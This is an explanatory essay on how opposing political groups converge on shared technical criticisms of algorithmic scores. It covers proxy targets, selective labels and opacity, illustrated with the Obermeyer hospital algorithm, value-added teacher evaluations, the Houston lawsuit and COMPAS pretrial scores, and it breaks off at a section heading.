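# How opposing political groups unite around the same technical criticism of an AI system, and whether the resulting rules last

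## One technical flaw, several political objections

Governments, hospitals, lenders and schools use algorithms to score people on, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend, how much care a patient will need or how well a teacher teaches. Objections to these scores tend to follow politics. A civil-rights group may object that courts using a score jail the wrong people, while a victims' group may object that they free the wrong people. But opposed groups have often made the same technical criticism of the same system, and some of these alliances have changed the law. Here, a *shared criticism* means a claim about a system's data, target or workings that opposed groups both make and that the same evidence would confirm or refute.

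Three flaws recur, and one system can have all of them. A system with a *proxy target* predicts or optimises a measurable quantity instead of what people care about, such as arrests instead of crimes. An *unobserved outcome* is a result nobody saw because the decision prevented it, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released. With an *opaque model*, the people affected cannot inspect how it reaches its results, because it is secret, too complex, or both.

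### Proxy targets

Take two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, with 1,000 residents each. In both, 20% of residents commit one offence in a year, so each has 200 offenders. Police detect 30% of the offences in Eastside and 60% in Westside. They therefore make 60 arrests in Eastside and 120 in Westside, and the arrest rates are 6% and 12%. Leaving false arrests aside,

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(detection, given an offence)

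A score trained on arrest records estimates a person's likelihood of arrest. It can be exactly right about arrests and still rate Westside residents as twice as risky as Eastside residents who offend just as often.

One critic says that the score overstates the risk in Westside, and another says that it understates the risk in Eastside. The true offending rate is 20% in both places, so the raw figures of 6% for Eastside and 12% for Westside are both too low. If an analyst corrects them using the average detection rate, 45%, the estimate for Eastside becomes 13.3%, which is 6.7 points too low, and the estimate for Westside becomes 26.7%, which is 6.7 points too high. Both critics are right about the same error. Their political aims differ, since one wants fewer Westside residents in jail and the other wants more attention to offenders in Eastside.

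The error can also grow by itself. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal-justice risk tools, notes that if police send more patrols to places with high scores, arrests there can rise while crime stays the same. If Westside's detection rate rises to 75%, its arrest rate becomes 15% with the same 200 offenders, and next year's data will seem to confirm the score.

The bias in arrest data can run against different groups. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that the likelihood of arrest varies a great deal by place and type of offence, and that for assault and robbery it is generally higher for White offenders. Lower arrest rates in jurisdictions with larger shares of Black offenders explain most of that pattern. The paper offers two possible reasons: police may put fewer resources into the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and communities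 with a history of over-policing may cooperate less with officers. Given this pattern, a score trained on arrests for assault would tend to understate the risk of some Black offenders, the reverse of the usual complaint. Arrests are still a poor measure of crime, but the group they disadvantage changes with the offence and the city, so a coalition's members can each cite real cases that suit them.

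### Health costs in place of illness

A well-documented example comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American hospitals used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this class covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital's system flagged patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for a decision.

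The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical spending, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poor patients from care, and to discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and the health system. They then simulated a corrected list, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments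 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the cause, the team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

A hospital manager with no interest in racial equity also had reason to object. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, but the patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for only 18.7% of avoidable costs, compared with 21.5% for those ranked highest by the model trained on avoidable costs. Critics could object to the choice of target on civil-rights or budget grounds, and changing it partly addressed both objections.

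The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Human review, which legislators often propose as a remedy, left most of the proxy error in place. Doctors made the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. A random draw from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

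### Unobserved outcomes

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and police rearrest 90 of the 600, or 15%. What would the rearrest rate have been if judges had released all 1,000?

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, write the difficulty as Y = ZY\*. Here Y\* is the outcome of interest, Z is 1 if anyone gets to observe it and 0 if not, and Y is what ends up in the data. For the 400 detained defendants Z is 0, and Y\* is lost. Let q be the share of those 400 whom police would have rearrested. Then

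rate if all had been released = (90 + 400q) ÷ 1,000 = 9% + (40% × q)

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies anywhere from 9% to 49%. More data of the same kind, even on a million defendants, would leave the range 40 points wide if the proportions stayed the same, because its width is the share of people detained. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) sets out the general logic. The whole population is a mixture of a part the data cover and a part they do not, so what we know about the covered part limits the possible values for the whole.

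Careless coding of the data can hide the missing outcomes. In the formula Y = ZY\*, a detained defendant gets a zero, the same as a released defendant who stayed out of trouble. An analyst who drops the Z column therefore counts the 400 detained defendants as successes and reports 9%. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) avoids this by allowing the outcome to be 0, 1 or "not observed".

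Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that it arises wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out, not only in courts. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Each side can fill the gap as it likes. A prosecutor who thinks that judges detain the dangerous might set q at 60%, which makes the overall rate 33%. A defence lawyer who thinks that people sit in jail because they cannot afford bail might set it at 10%, which makes the rate 13%. No record of past releases contradicts either of them. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) calls such assumptions nonrefutable and observes that an analyst can hold to one forever without committing any error of logic. He calls it "dueling certitudes"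 when two camps do this with opposite assumptions.

Researchers also have to fill the gap, and many extrapolate from the released defendants or substitute another outcome they can observe, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). These methods can go wrong because judges may have seen something in the courtroom, never recorded in the file, that affected both their decision and the defendant's later conduct. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which assumes a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. Assuming a bad outcome for all 400 detainees would give 49%, the top of the range.

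The same problem affects accuracy figures. Suppose a tool had predicted "no rearrest" for the 600 released defendants and "rearrest" for the 400 detained. Its predictions can be checked only for the released defendants, and it was right about 510 of them, or 85%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have been rearrested if released.

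Some conclusions hold despite the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by how closely two groups' rates of favourable decisions match. For some existing tools, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the missing outcomes would have turned out, so a critic who has that result doesn't need to guess q.

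Most critics do not have it, and the safest claim for them to share is that it is missing. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that conclusions resting on weak assumptions can win wide consensus, while those that need strong ones invite sharp disagreement. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer can both sign a statement that nobody knows how accurate the tool is for the people it would jail, even though they could not agree on a value for q. They still face political pressure to give one. In his 2011 paper, Manski retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" to an economist who had offered him a forecast as a range.

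### Opaque models

Opacity limits what critics can find out, and a system can be opaque without making any mistakes. Suppose a benefits office refuses an applicant whose file shows two missed appointments and three changes of address. The office might refuse anyone with two missed appointments, or it might refuse anyone with three changes of address. The applicant would get the same letter under either rule. One rule may be lawful and the other unlawful, but the applicant cannot tell which the office used.

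The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of entries in a file. A file with n yes/no entries can take 2ⁿ forms, and a rule assigns "accept" or "refuse" to each form, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. With ten entries, there are 1,024 possible files and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and a single refusal excludes half of those rules. Outsiders can learn more about the rule if they can submit invented files. For example, submitting the same file with only one address would distinguish between the two rules above.

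Tests of that kind can document a disparity, but explaining it takes the training data, the prediction method and the objective the designers chose. Independent researchers rarely have these because, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, companies usually keep widely used algorithms proprietary. Obermeyer's team had all three, so they could trace the hospital score's bias to its target. Without that access, outsiders may not be able to tell that a model has a proxy target or an unobserved outcome. Critics can all demand to see inside the model even if one suspects racial bias and another suspects political bias.

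How to fix a model's opacity depends on what causes it. Publishing a model ends secrecy but does little to explain one with billions of numerical settings, which people still can't interpret after downloading it.

### When two criticisms are the same

Two criticisms are technically identical if any finding that confirms or refutes one does the same to the other. To apply this test, one identifies what measurement would make each critic withdraw the criticism, regardless of the harm each names or the remedy each wants (a ban, repair, disclosure, testing or human review).

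For Eastside and Westside, the answer is the detection rate in each place, which researchers could estimate by comparing surveys of crime victims with arrest records. If both rates were 45%, police would have made 90 arrests in each neighbourhood, and both complaints would be unfounded.

Many groups that appear to share a technical criticism are making different ones. "The tool frees dangerous people" and "the tool jails harmless people" are both complaints about accuracy, but they require different evidence. The 90 rearrests are evidence about the first claim, while only the missing outcomes of the 400 detainees could test the second. A critic could therefore prove either claim without showing whether the other is true.

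The word "biased" causes even more confusion, because people use it while holding different standards of fairness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether an offender will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated *equalised odds*, because among people with the same actual outcome, the rate of correct predictions differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that it satisfied *calibration*, meaning that people with the same prediction reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Other researchers then proved that no score can meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. If two groups call a score biased but hold these different standards, evidence that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

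Once a criticism passes the test, the flaw, the harm and the remedy come apart cleanly, and opponents can agree on the flaw alone.

| Flaw both critics name | Evidence that would settle it | Harms they name | Remedies they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score predicts arrests, not crimes | Detection rates in each neighbourhood | Westside residents lose their liberty; Eastside victims lack protection | Abolish the score; retrain it so that Eastside scores rise |
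| Nobody has seen outcomes for detained defendants | Outcomes for a random sample released against the tool's advice | Needless jailing; false assurance about public safety | Ban the tool; test it before courts rely on it |
| Applicants cannot learn why the office refused them | Inspection of the rule, its data and its target | Wrongful refusals; officials who answer to nobody | Publish the rule; give a human the final decision |

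The evidence in the middle row is the hardest to get. A court would have to randomly release some of the people a tool marks as dangerous, and few elected officials would publicly support that. Without this evidence, a shared criticism about unobserved outcomes can go unrefuted for years, which helps the coalition that makes it but also keeps its members from learning which of them was right.

### Two accounts of unlikely alliances

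Legal theory and economics each have an older account of how people who disagree on principle come to act together. Neither was about algorithms.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argues that parties to a legal dispute try to agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to settle fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He regards this habit as a source of social stability and a way for diverse people to show one another respect. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he extends the idea from courts to democratic discussion. The lectures open with a passage from John Stuart Mill on how people with different ultimate standards often agree about secondary ends.

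Sunstein's later restatement, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), distinguishes agreement on abstract formulas, such as "equality under the law", from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. In debates over AI rules, "this score predicts arrests, not crimes" is a particular claim, and "algorithms should be fair" is an abstract formula that people can endorse while meaning opposite things.

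Bruce Yandle's account is less flattering to the participants. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle, an economist, was surprised to find that industries sometimes feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he wrote in 1983 as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains this with the example of Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists lobby openly for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they shut down the competition. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

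Neither account quite fits groups that share a technical criticism, because such groups agree on a modest reason but may not agree on a result. Sunstein's parties agree on a result and on a modest reason for it. Yandle's agree on a result but share no reason for it, so they would fail the identity test, because proof that Sunday drinking does no harm would weaken the Baptists' case but would not change the bootleggers' motive.

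Yandle also argued that a regulation won through a difficult political bargain is hard to reform, because its supporters on both sides will defend what they worked to get. He thought the balance could be upset by new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in costs, or new information showing voters that they gain less than they had thought. New technology is a serious threat to bargains over AI, which can change within months. Elections are another risk. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) finds that the public-interest arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next, so an alliance may need a new Baptist after an election.

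### Why blocking takes less agreement than writing a rule

Groups in a *blocking coalition* join to stop or repeal something and need not agree on a replacement. A *rule-writing coalition* forms to enact a requirement, so its members must agree on the text. This difference appears even when everyone accepts the same facts.

In the arrest score example, officials could keep the score, abolish it, or retrain it so that Eastside residents get the higher scores their offending warrants. Defence lawyers would most like to abolish it, but they would rather keep it than retrain it, because retraining would put more Eastside residents in jail. A victims' group would most like to retrain it, but would rather leave decisions to judges than keep a score that rates Eastside offenders as safe. Both groups prefer abolition to the present score, while only the victims' group prefers retraining to it. Officials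 therefore abolish the score without fixing the flaw, and judges return to their own judgement, using the same arrest records and knowing no more about what detained people would have done if released.

Rules that require testing give allies more to disagree about. An *evaluation requirement*, a legal duty to test an AI system or to let others test it, has to state who does the testing, what data they use, what threshold the system must meet, who sees the results, and what happens if it fails. Suppose two groups have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of these five points, independently. The chance that they agree on all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Negotiators can trade one clause for another, so the odds may be better, but every added clause gives someone a reason to leave the coalition. A group that only wants to block something has to decide only whether it would prefer to have it.

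Repeal leaves no rule for anyone to defend, and the tool's supporters can return with a revised version that suits one half of the alliance. If Yandle is right about hard-won bargains, a testing rule that opposed groups wrote together should be harder to overturn than a repeal.

Drafters can make agreement easier by using vague language, like the abstract formulas that Sunstein described. The European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy of high-risk systems. Liu and colleagues warn that judging whether a system meets that standard from observed outcomes alone may give the wrong answer. For the tool with 1,000 defendants, a vendor could report 85% and a critic could answer that the true figure may be 51%. Both would have calculated correctly, and a regulator or a court would have to decide what "appropriate" means.

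## Test scores as a measure of teaching, 2009 to 2017

The longest record of such an alliance comes from American public schools. *The Lasting Benefits of Tougher Tenure Rules* (Taylor, 2026) describes how, for most of the past century, districts paid teachers by their qualifications and years of service, and after three years gave them tenure, a lasting protection against dismissal. Formal evaluations were infrequent, and the economist Matthew Kraft called them "largely perfunctory" in an interview for Toch's *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn't — Succeeded*. Almost every teacher got the highest rating, according to the Fordham Institute's *How Did Teacher Evaluation Become a Thing?*, whose author took part in the later reforms. An influential report, *The Widget Effect*, made the same complaint. The report's defenders argued that schools could not help weak teachers or keep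 strong ones without telling them apart, and many reformers turned to pupils' test scores to do so.

### How value-added scoring works

A *value-added score* credits a teacher with the amount by which pupils do better than their past results would suggest. An analyst first uses the records of many pupils to predict each pupil's score this year from scores in earlier years, sometimes with other data about the pupil. The analyst then subtracts the prediction from the actual score and averages the differences over the class:

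value-added = average of (actual score − predicted score)

Suppose that across a state the best prediction of a pupil's score this year is 12 points plus 0.8 times last year's score. A teacher has three pupils who scored 40, 50 and 60 last year, so their predicted scores are 44, 52 and 60. They actually score 47, 51 and 67. The differences are +3, −1 and +7, and their average, +3, is the teacher's value-added score. Because the predictions take last year's scores into account, a teacher gets no credit for having pupils who started ahead.

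Test gains are a proxy for good teaching, since schools also want pupils to learn things that no test covers. The prediction is also a substitute for what the same pupils would have scored that year with a different teacher, which nobody can observe.

Chance also affects teachers' scores. Suppose luck and home life make pupils' scores vary around their predictions with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. The average for a class of 25 then has a standard deviation of 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points, and an exactly average teacher will score more than 2 points below average about one year in six. With three years of classes, the chance falls to about one in 24. Teachers' actual scores do vary from year to year, as Chalkbeat's *No thanks, Obama* (2019) reported, and some researchers caution against using them for that reason.

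### Federal grants and waivers

In 2009 the Obama administration launched Race to the Top, a competition that offered states $4.35 billion in grants for adopting certain policies. One of these policies was using pupils' achievement data in teacher evaluations (Education Week, 2021). The No Child Left Behind Act, then the main federal education law, required every pupil to reach grade level in reading and maths by 2014. In 2011 the Department of Education offered to waive some of the act's requirements for states that tied teacher evaluations to pupils' results, and most states eventually got these waivers. The number of states using data on pupils' growth in evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 at the end of 2015 (Education Week, 2017).

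Many teachers had no state test for their grade or subject. Some districts wrote new tests, some asked teachers to write their own, and others used results from elsewhere in the school. Chalkbeat reported that half of New York City's teachers had ratings in 2016 that depended partly on subjects they did not teach. The Education Commission of the States' *Use of Student Test Scores in Teacher Evaluations* counted seven states that required schoolwide results in individual teachers' ratings and 11 more that explicitly allowed them. A music teacher's rating could therefore rise or fall with the school's maths results.

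### The statistical dispute

Whether the scores measure teaching depends on how schools assign pupils to classes. If a principal gives the most motivated pupils to one teacher, and past scores do not reflect their motivation, the formula will credit that teacher with progress the pupils would have made anyway.

The economist Jesse Rothstein devised a test for this in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*. A fifth-grade teacher cannot have affected what pupils learned in fourth grade, so if the formula shows such an effect, it must be picking up differences between the pupils. Rothstein tried three common versions on data from North Carolina, and all three failed badly. He also found that teachers' measured effects faded quickly and were at best weakly related to long-run effects.

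*Assessing the Rothstein Falsification Test* replies that this failure is "not definitive in showing bias". An earlier version, *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, explains why. Schools do sort pupils, but they may do so by last year's scores, which most value-added formulas already adjust for. In that case, next year's teacher would seem to predict past gains even though the formula treated this year's teachers fairly. The sorting causes bias only if schools use something the formula leaves out, and Rothstein's test cannot tell the two cases apart.

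To distinguish them, researchers need information that the formula lacks. For *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked tax records to school data on 2.5 million children in grades 3 to 8. The tax records described the children's parents, so the team could check whether some teachers scored high because they taught children from better-off homes. The team also checked what happened when teaching staff changed. If a teacher with a high score joins a grade and the score reflects teaching, that grade's results should rise by about the amount the score predicts. The team found no evidence of bias in either check. The later *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (2014) reports "little bias" in formulas that control for pupils' earlier scores.

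Pupils of high-scoring teachers were also more likely to attend college and less likely to have children as teenagers. Having a teacher one standard deviation above average for a single grade raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1%. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the present value of a typical class's lifetime income by more than $250,000. In a class of 25 to 30 pupils, that is about $8,000 to $10,000 each.

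This is the best evidence that the scores capture something real, and it answers much of Rothstein's challenge. But anyone who was 28 by 2011 had finished eighth grade by about 1997, long before Race to the Top tied teachers' careers to the scores. Teachers then had less reason to drill pupils for the test, so the earnings results cannot show that a high score still reflected good teaching once jobs depended on it. The checks for bias also concern averages over many teachers. Even if scores are right on average, chance alone can put an ordinary teacher near the bottom in a given year, and that teacher could be dismissed as a result.

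The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (April 2014) addressed the use of these models in high-stakes decisions such as pay, tenure and dismissal. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), a research group that favours using pupils' growth in evaluations, summarised the statisticians' concerns: the models measure correlation and not causation, they don't necessarily predict long-range outcomes, and teachers account for only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' growth. The effect of having a better teacher is still far from trivial, even though at least 86% of the variation has other causes. Statisticians compute these percentages from squared differences, so the effect depends on the square root. A teacher one standard deviation above average would raise pupils' growth by between √0.01 and √0.14, or 0.1 to 0.37 standard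 deviations.

The press treated the statement as damaging to the method. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* described it as a list of strengths and weaknesses that took no position on policy. SAS, a software company that sold one of the best-known formulas, replied in *Advocating for a robust value-added implementation* (2014) that its models largely followed the statisticians' recommendations.

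### Unions, conservatives and the Every Student Succeeds Act

Teachers' unions objected that the scores were unfair to workers. Many states introduced the new evaluations at the same time as new academic standards and tests, so teachers were judged on material they had barely been trained to teach. The unions also argued that the scores narrowed teaching. Courthouse News reported that critics in Houston said such exams made teachers limit their lesson plans to the test questions and encouraged memorisation over critical thinking. A North Carolina education official told Education Week (2019) that teachers were too worried about losing their jobs to use the growth data to improve.

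Many conservatives objected to federal control of local schools. The waivers were a good example of this control, because a state could escape one set of federal demands only by accepting another. The right was not united, though. The Fordham Institute, a right-leaning think tank, published the defence of the reforms quoted above. A participant in the Obama administration's effort later wrote in Education Next that the unpopular evaluations had helped produce a backlash against a strong federal role in education generally.

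Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act in December 2015. The bill passed the House by 359 votes to 64 and the Senate by 85 to 12, with only Republicans voting against it, and President Obama signed it. Education Week (2016) explained that states no longer had to base teacher evaluations in significant part on test scores, as the waivers had required. The act also bars future secretaries of education from trying to influence how states evaluate teachers. Chalkbeat wrote that unions on the left and sceptics of federal involvement on the right were in "rare agreement" on this point.

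The unions and conservatives agreed on the result without sharing a technical criticism. Proof that value-added scores were accurate would have undercut the unions' claim of unfairness, but a conservative who thought Washington should not evaluate teachers could have accepted the proof and still voted for the act. The alliance is closer to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, who supported the same law for different reasons, than to two groups criticizing the same flaw. It was also a blocking coalition, since the act let states decide how to judge teachers. The state laws that Washington had encouraged remained law.

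### The Houston lawsuit

Houston's teachers attacked the scores on different grounds. In 2011 the city's school district licensed SAS's formula, the Educational Value-Added Assessment System. The results made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from the 2011–12 to the 2015–16 school year, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret. Neither the teachers nor the district could get a copy, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*.

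Seven teachers and their union sued the Houston Independent School District in May 2014. They argued, among other things, that the district was violating the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away something a person has a right to, including a protected public job. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas called the suit the first in its circuit about using private algorithms to dismiss public school teachers. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith saw nothing inherently wrong with an employer wanting to quantify performance, but he wrote that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The education historian Diane Ravitch reproduced the passage in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017).

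This argument worked without proof that any particular score was wrong. Teachers could demand to check the arithmetic whether they trusted value-added scoring or despised it, and none of them could do so. The remedy also let the court avoid making SAS reveal its trade secret. The court held that when an agency bases high-stakes job decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*).

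The ruling allowed the case to proceed, and the district settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the Houston federation's national union, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as the teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. That promise is narrower than the union's celebrations suggested, because it covers only dismissals and still allows them if teachers can check the formula.

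### What the states kept

After federal pressure ended, some states stopped requiring growth measures sooner than others. Education Week (2019) reported that Alaska, Arkansas, Kansas, Kentucky, North Carolina and Oklahoma had done so by January 2019, and that New York's legislature voted that month to make state test scores optional and leave the choice of assessments to districts and collective bargaining. One in five New York pupils had refused the state tests in 2015. Maine let a steering committee, made up largely of teachers appointed by the local union, choose the criteria.

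NCTQ counted 43 states that required growth measures in 2015, 34 in 2019 and 30 in November 2022. Its most recent published count, in *Teacher Evaluation*, lists 21 states and Washington, D.C., without the requirement, which leaves 29 states with it. Illinois has since dropped its mandate, so the number should now be 28 unless another state has changed its law. A decade after Congress removed the federal incentive, that is still almost twice the 2009 figure.

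These counts overstate how many states use value-added scores, because they include any required measure of pupils' growth. NCTQ's *Do states require student growth data to be included in teacher evaluations?* included Nevada among its 30 states, for example, although Nevada had given growth no weight in the 2021–22 school year before raising it to 15%. According to Mills's *Student Growth Models* (2025), nearly half of states track growth mainly with *student growth percentiles*, which rank a pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar past scores.

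In Illinois, the politics changed when the choice belonged to the state. A 2010 state law had required districts to use growth measures, and a 2025 bill let each district decide. The state Senate passed the bill 54–0, according to PolicyRisk's *Illinois SB0028* (2025). The House passed it 92–21, with most House Republicans voting no, as Chalkbeat reported in *Illinois poised to end mandate that educator evaluations include student test scores* (2025). Many Republicans preferred to keep the scores once there was no federal mandate to oppose, but the unanimous Senate vote makes it hard to call this a party position. A follow-up law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0646*, changed the rule for deadlocks starting in July 2026. If the parties cannot agree on whether to use a growth measure and no collective bargaining agreement includes one, the measure is dropped from the evaluation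 plan, so opponents of the scores in such a district can remove them by withholding agreement.

### What the reform did for pupils

*Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) used differences in when states adopted the reforms to estimate their effect nationwide. It found no effect on achievement on average, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.017 standard deviations. The Hechinger Report noted that pupils' results improved in about six states and fell in about six others. The team first posted these findings in December 2021, so they played no part in the early retreat. Congress had acted six years earlier, and by 2019 the number of states with the requirement had already fallen by nine.

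Kraft, Brunner and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher Accountability Reforms and the Supply and Quality of New Teachers*, found that the reforms reduced the number of newly qualified teachers and left more posts unfilled, particularly in schools that already struggled to hire. But the new teachers were less likely to have attended unselective universities. Principals still rated the vast majority of teachers effective or better, which was the pattern that had prompted the reforms.

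Some places did much better. Wyckoff (2026), in *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?*, contrasts meaningful gains in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, D.C., with little or no gain in 44 state systems, Houston and a well-funded trial at seven sites. He concludes that the policy failed in implementation, not design. An earlier version of the national study, *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), offers possible explanations including political opposition, limited capacity, and the lack of higher pay to offset lower job security. It also found little sign that more rigorous designs worked better.

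Tennessee went further than most states by making tenure depend on high ratings in a teacher's fourth and fifth years. Taylor compared teachers there with teachers of similar experience from before the change. The new evaluations raised performance by 2.4% of a standard deviation of pupils' test scores, and the tenure rule added another 2.3% for the early-career teachers it covered. The combined gain is almost three times the smallest national effect that Bleiberg and colleagues could rule out. But Taylor measured performance by value-added, which also counted towards the teachers' ratings. The gains could therefore reflect better preparation for the test as well as, or instead of, better teaching, so a union that objects to the measure has little reason to accept his results.

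## Risk scores for pretrial release, 2016 to 2020

In the years when teachers could lose their jobs over value-added scores, American courts were adopting risk scores that could keep people in jail before any conviction. After an arrest, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. Many judges set *money bail*, a sum the defendant loses by failing to return to court. Defendants who can't raise the sum may pay a bail agent a non-refundable fee to guarantee it, and those who can't afford the fee stay in jail.

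Reformers wanted judges to base pretrial release on defendants' risk instead of their wealth, and algorithms seemed to offer a way to measure that risk. *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*, an opinion piece against the algorithms, described them as "the darling of bail reform" across the political spectrum. By 2020, bail agents, sheriffs and racial-justice groups in California were all asking voters to reject the algorithms.

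### How a pretrial score works

Developers of pretrial risk scores start with the records of past defendants whom judges released. They identify those who missed a court date or were arrested again before trial, and look for facts in the records that were more common among them. Each such fact adds points to a defendant's score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, uses nine facts, including age, past convictions and earlier failures to appear, according to Local News Matters. Northpointe's COMPAS draws on 137 questions, some of which defendants answer themselves.

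Officials then choose which totals count as low, medium or high risk, so a score ranks defendants but does not determine how many go to jail. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that opposes the tools, points out that whoever controls these cut-offs can lower them to lock up as many people as they want.

Like the scores for Eastside and Westside, pretrial tools partly measure where police make arrests. Past arrests can raise a defendant's score, and many tools use a new arrest as their measure of danger. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, a letter to officials considering such tools, Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues (2019) noted that Colorado's tool counted any new criminal filing as a risk to public safety, even one for a traffic stop. They added that police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter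 of reported property crimes.

Outcomes are missing from the training data because developers can learn only from people whom judges released. If judges jailed nearly everyone who had missed court three times, the few they released may have had an advantage not recorded in the file, such as a sister who promised to drive them to the hearing. A tool trained on those few will underestimate the risk of the next defendant who has missed court three times but has no such help.

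### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly for pretrial release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request, kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and they treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". Their counts for the people they could follow for two years give these results:

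| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number followed | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the two rows of errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to be rated higher-risk. Among those who did, White defendants were more likely to be rated lower-risk. Northpointe defended the score with the last row, where the races differ by only four points. It said the test was informative and classified Black and White defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that this was how the score looked to judges, and that it looked very different to the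 people it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had assembled their two-year data. The error raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the 51% and 39% in the table are probably too high as well. But it hardly changed the misclassification rates, and ProPublica's main finding stands.

Defendants had little chance to examine any of this. ProPublica reported that Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Idaho banned that kind of secrecy for pretrial tools in 2019.

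### Why no score could satisfy both sides

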